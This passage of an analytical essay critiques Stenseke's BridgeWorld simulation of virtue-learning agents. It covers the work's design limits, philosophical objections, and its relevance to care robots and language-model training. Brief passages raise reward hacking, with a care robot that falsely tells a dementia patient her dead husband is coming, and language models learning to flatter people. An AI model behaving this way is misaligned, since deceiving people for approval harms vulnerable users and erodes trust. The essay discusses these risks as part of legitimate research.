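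Stenseke also published results for only one group of settings, and the ranking may depend on them. If stream levels ran from −1 to 0 instead of from −1 to +1, every rescue would be worth attempting, and a population with courage +1 would lose 0.5 agents per fall, the lowest number possible. The recklessness that held back the P/B agents would no longer hurt them, and they might match the S/S agents.

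The learning rate, which is the same for every agent in BridgeWorld, could also matter. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes populations of selfish, short-sighted learners that can avoid getting stuck in a state where everyone always refuses to cooperate, if their learning speeds vary enough. In his 2025 thesis, Stenseke writes that his work on BridgeWorld taught him how seemingly minor details, such as learning rates and the timing of updates, can decide whether a system works well or fails entirely. This makes the lack of published runs with other settings a bigger problem.

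The experiment also lacks agents that don't rely on virtues. Even the NL agents act on virtue values, so the experiment only compares ways of changing a character. A program with the fixed rule "attempt a rescue only if the stream level is below 0" would reach the floor of 7.5 drownings a day from the first day, with no learning. So would a program that calculated the expected deaths. Stenseke doesn't claim that virtue ethics is fundamentally superior to the other theories, and his results don't support such a claim.

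A fairer comparison could follow the 2023 study by Tennant and colleagues, who gave agents with utilitarian, rule-based, virtue-based and selfish rewards the same learning method and had them play the same three games. Stenseke had hoped to develop benchmarks for moral machines, but he concludes in his thesis that machines built on different theories for different environments can't be compared. That objection wouldn't apply to a test within BridgeWorld, because the rule-following and virtue-learning agents would share an environment.

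Stenseke also did not test whether his agents' characters last. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a virtue should hold up when an agent's partners or incentives change, and they propose swapping the partners or reversing the incentives to test this. Stenseke kept the e-type fixed throughout each run. If an agent with courage +1 switched to a selfish e-type, it would need only twenty lessons to reach −1 at a learning rate of 0.1.

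## Are the agents virtuous, and does the method carry over to real AI systems?

Stenseke calls his agents virtuous because trained traits drive what they do. But if twenty lessons can turn a brave agent into a coward, it may never have been brave. Some critics would object that the agents have little to do with virtue ethics, and others that no machine could be virtuous.

### Consequentialism in disguise

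The agents learn their traits from outcomes, which looks like consequentialism with a learning step added. Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while an agent's character determines how it acts.

This is true of the agents, but a consequentialist could have built them too. Consequentialism is a theory of what makes acts right, and it doesn't require anyone to calculate before each act. In his thesis, Stenseke gives the example of drivers who stop at a red light because the traffic rule does the most good overall, not because stopping does the most good on that occasion. A consequentialist could train agents to be courageous for the same reason.

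The selfish agents reveal a bigger gap in the reply. They have the same three traits and learning rule as the others, and they also act from their character. Stenseke concedes that they become virtuous only in the sense that they learn to maximize their selfish behaviour. Acting from a trained character is therefore not enough to make a program virtuous. In this model, the e-type separates virtues from vices, and the designer needs another moral theory or good judgement to choose it.

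Aristotelians tie virtue to flourishing more closely than Stenseke does. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, treat ethical conduct as a necessary part of flourishing, so nobody could flourish by being selfish. In Stenseke's design, virtues are only a means to a higher e-value. Stenseke notes that Berberich and Diepold instead had virtues such as prudence, temperance and gentleness shape the reward. Their version could rule out a selfish e-type, but the designer would have to define the virtues first, which is the problem Stenseke's reward was supposed to solve.

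The objection also applies more to the general design than to the agents Stenseke ran, because BridgeWorld rewards the kinds of action on a list, whatever happens afterwards. That looks more like a set of duties than a calculation of consequences.

### Rules with adjustable numbers

Stenseke also expects critics to say his model is really deontological, since an agent seems to follow rules such as "if courage > 0 → save agent". He answers that the traits are meant to produce behaviour that suits the context, in situations where such rules don't apply. He also repeats his point that a large network can do more than follow rules.

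That point doesn't apply to the BridgeWorld agents, because they contain no networks. They respond to one another using only three comparisons between a virtue value and a threshold. Learning changes the virtue values, but it never adds a rule or a new factor to an existing rule.

Following a rule doesn't make an agent a deontologist. Deontologists believe that some acts are required or forbidden in themselves, and an agent can act on a threshold without any such belief. The charge of deontology therefore fails, but so does the claim that these particular agents are sensitive to context in ways that rules can't capture. Stenseke himself doesn't strictly separate virtue ethics and deontology. He writes that an agent takes on the rigor of deontology when designers wire a situation directly to an action.

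### Would a utilitarian machine do better?

In 2020 Bauer argued that a two-level utilitarian machine would be better than a virtuous one. Such a machine follows established moral rules and calculates utility when the rules are not enough. Bauer was criticizing Howard and Muntean's proposal, but Stenseke considered and rejected all four of his arguments in the 2021 design paper.

| Bauer's argument | Stenseke's answer |
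|---|---|
| Conditional rules can do the work of character traits. | Traits are for situations that simple rules don't cover. |
| "Virtue" is an intangible concept that makes design harder. | Virtues can be defined by their function: they help an agent achieve its e-type. |
| Designers can load a utilitarian machine with widely accepted rules, such as human rights and legal codes. | Learning is the best way to get a machine to apply such rules properly, and designers can build accepted values into the e-type if they can formalize them. |
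| A machine that follows moral rules would behave better than typical humans, while a virtuous machine would copy typical humans. | Imitation is indeed not enough, which is why the agents also need a reward. |

BridgeWorld supports Bauer on the first point. A fixed rule based on the stream level would handle rescues at least as well as any trained courage value, and nothing unexpected happens in the simulation that would make the rule fail. Stenseke's case is stronger on the second point. His program uses and updates a number for courage without trouble, and utility is no more tangible than virtue until someone defines it.

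Bauer's third argument points to a practical advantage. Stenseke's populations start with random virtues, and agents drown while the others learn. No hospital would accept a machine that learned that way. Putting accepted values into the e-type doesn't solve this, because the agent still has to learn how to act on them. Direct wiring would help, but it would also make the agent more like Bauer's.

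On the fourth point, Stenseke doubts that exemplars limit how good learners can become. A student may have better judgement or more willpower than the teacher, and people also use bad examples to learn what to avoid. In BridgeWorld, however, an agent that has copied its exemplar can surpass the exemplar only through what it learns afterwards.

*Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) compares Bauer's machine with Howard and Muntean's and finds crucial problems in both, which it traces to the complex relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning.

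Stenseke thinks the best machine would combine all three theories, which narrows the dispute. He writes that an artificial agent would be virtuous only if it respected important moral rules and considered the outcomes of its actions. The BridgeWorld agents aren't virtuous by that standard, because they have no moral rules apart from their thresholds, and a generous agent will give away the food it needs to survive the day.

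### Acting voluntarily and for the right reasons

Sison and Redín reject the idea of artificial moral agents. They wrote before the BridgeWorld paper, but their argument applies to it. Following Aristotle, they hold that moral agents act voluntarily, meaning that they act from their own will and know what they are doing and why. They judge an act by what the agent does, the intention behind it, and the circumstances, and they hold that a flaw in any of these makes the act bad. For example, giving money to the poor is not generous if the giver does it for publicity rather than to help.

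Sison and Redín argue that machines can't act voluntarily because they have no desires and don't understand their goals. People set the goal, and the machine only works out how to reach it. Sison and Redín also argue that moral goodness belongs to a person as a whole, whereas a chess program is good only at chess.

Praise trains the praise/blame agents but plays no part in their decisions. They don't attempt rescues in order to be praised, so the publicity example doesn't fit them. They have neither a good motive nor a bad one, so an Aristotelian wouldn't call them courageous.

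The argument seems too strong where it disqualifies a character just because it has an outside origin, since people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. The more important difference is that people can reconsider their goals. Stenseke imagines a woman named Ewa who pursues fame and fortune until a wise elder convinces her that she is neglecting love and friendship. She then changes her idea of a good life and begins to develop other virtues. BridgeWorld agents can't do this because their e-types never change.

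Stenseke grants in his thesis that some readers may find it extremely provocative to describe such human qualities in computational terms. He replies that his framework is an adaptable blueprint for machines in morally significant roles, not a plan for building artificial humans. It therefore uses functional substitutes for these qualities. The machine pursues goals without reflecting on them as a person would, its autonomy allows human operators to intervene, and its reward function serves some of the functions of preferences without any capacity to suffer. Stenseke thinks building machines with the actual human qualities is currently infeasible and would be ethically risky, partly because a conscious machine might suffer.

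Stenseke also asks whether people themselves meet the traditional standard. Unconscious processes seem to drive much of human behaviour, so the fully rational and autonomous moral agent may be an ideal rather than a description of real people. That weakens the contrast between people and machines but doesn't remove it, because even a person who often acts on impulse can sometimes give a reason or be talked out of a plan.

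Stenseke's reply justifies the project but not calling the agents virtuous. Sison and Redín could accept everything he built and still deny that it is virtuous. The disagreement matters in practice when something goes wrong, because Sison and Redín assign praise and blame to the people behind a machine. A functional account of virtue gives no reason to shift that blame to the machine, but the public might do so anyway. Stenseke cites an experiment in which people were willing to attribute moral character to AIs, although they made weaker moral judgements about AIs than about humans.

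### What would have to hold outside the simulation

Even if we accept a functional idea of virtue, the agents would have to work in environments that Stenseke didn't design. He lists four assumptions behind his framework, and an invented case helps to show how demanding they are. A resident with dementia asks her care home's companion robot when her husband, who died years ago, will visit.

- The framework assumes accurate links between situations, virtues, actions, outcomes and feedback. The resident's question sounds like a request for information, but she may be lonely or frightened. Stenseke warns that such links can be immensely harder to establish in the real world.
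- It assumes a satisfactory way of settling conflicts between virtues. Honesty favors telling the resident that her husband is dead, while compassion favors sparing her the news. Stenseke avoided such cases by giving each kind of situation one virtue. He notes that deontologists face the same problem when rules conflict.
- It assumes that a virtue is a mean between two extremes. Stenseke allows that some values may involve more than two extremes. The robot could be too blunt, too evasive or too sentimental, and a single scale from −1 to +1 can't represent all of these failures.
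- It assumes that designers can express the relevant goods as numbers. The robot can record whether the resident calmed down, but it is much harder to measure whether it treated her with dignity.

BridgeWorld also runs in orderly steps, whereas events in a care home overlap. Stenseke acknowledges that methods that work well in virtual settings are often hard to transfer to the real world.

A robot that could handle this conversation would need far more than three numbers, and Stenseke worries that people might not be able to understand it. We can easily explain that a BridgeWorld agent refused a rescue because its courage was 0.2 and the stream level was 0.5. A large enough network might be as hard to understand as a human brain, yet we expect moral agents to explain themselves. This is awkward for Stenseke because his answer to the rule-following objection depends on large networks. He mentions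 policy regularization as a possible remedy, which adjusts what an agent is trained to maximize so that its behaviour has a known character.

He also worries about reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to earn reward that its developers didn't intend. BridgeWorld agents have little opportunity for this because the simulation records what each agent did. The care robot would have many opportunities, and if its reward is the resident's gratitude, it may learn to tell her falsely that her husband is coming tomorrow.

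Berberich and Diepold hoped that temperance would keep a very powerful AI from seeking limitless self-improvement and harming people. In Stenseke's design, however, the reward trains temperance along with every other virtue, so training with a badly chosen reward could remove it.

### Stenseke's doubts about starting from theory

Stenseke (2022) questioned the use of moral theories as blueprints for machines in *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines*, which appeared the same year as the BridgeWorld paper. Stenseke argued that machines lack the abilities that would justify this use, including human-level autonomy and flexibility about norms. A machine built to follow a moral theory may be unable to set it aside when it gives an absurd answer, as a person can.

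In *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024), Stenseke examined how much time, memory and other resources moral decisions require. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size n, for example as 2ⁿ. A machine that plans a series of yes-or-no choices by checking every possible plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans to check for ten choices, but more than a quadrillion for fifty. As Stenseke summarizes the result in his thesis, nearly all the problems that consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics pose for machines are intractable unless something simplifies them.

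Rules and virtue ethics face this difficulty too. With rules, someone has to work out which ones are justified and how they apply, and with virtue ethics, the learning can itself be intractable. But training a character moves most of the work to before the agent has to act. A trained BridgeWorld agent then only has to compare two numbers, whereas a machine that first worked out all the consequences might not finish in time to save the fallen agent.

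In the thesis, Stenseke recommends starting from human practices and points out that this contradicts the subtitle, *Ethics from theory to machine implementation*. Designers should first find a practice, such as driving or elderly care, where letting a machine make some of the decisions would be justified and desirable. The practice then determines what the machine must be able to do and which standards it must meet. A self-driving car, for example, might follow the local road etiquette of a good chauffeur. If existing methods can't meet the standards, Stenseke thinks designers should do something other than build a machine.

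Stenseke developed BridgeWorld in the opposite order, starting with a theory and then building a world to try it in. He still supports the virtue framework, but now presents it as a general architecture that designers can adapt to a particular practice. This fits Coleman's idea that a machine's virtues depend on its job, but the e-type has to come from the practice, and Stenseke hasn't yet shown this working in a real practice.

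### Later agents and language models

Few other researchers have built virtue ethics into machines. The only examples Stenseke lists are his own papers, the formal system of Govindarajulu and colleagues, and a 2023 paper by Vishwanath and colleagues.

Tennant and colleagues also used reward to train virtuous agents, but they put the virtue, such as kindness or equality, in the reward itself. What the agents learn therefore depends heavily on how the designer defines the virtue. For example, when both players in their prisoner's dilemma refuse to cooperate, the payoffs are equal, so a reward for equality gives the players no reason to start cooperating.

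Stenseke's method was supposed to avoid such definitions by rewarding a goal and letting agents discover which traits serve it. But in BridgeWorld he decided in advance which acts would earn praise, so his praise/blame reward is closer to Tennant and colleagues' approach than his general theory suggests.

Language models have helped most with the first of Stenseke's four assumptions. In 2021 Stenseke wrote that no AI system could grasp rich contexts or follow common-sense psychology. Today's language models can do both well enough to recognize that the resident in the care home may need comfort more than information.

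The training of language models also has something in common with BridgeWorld. Developers reward responses that people prefer, which resembles a praise/blame e-type, and some deliberately train for character. Anthropic, for example, wrote a constitution describing the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. In both cases, training forms dispositions that later produce behaviour. But Anthropic describes the character in words beforehand, while Stenseke's agents start with random traits and change as they encounter one another. A language model also has no built-in number for honesty that its developers could look up.

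Praise encouraged recklessness in BridgeWorld, and a language model that learns from people's approval can similarly learn to flatter them when it should correct them.
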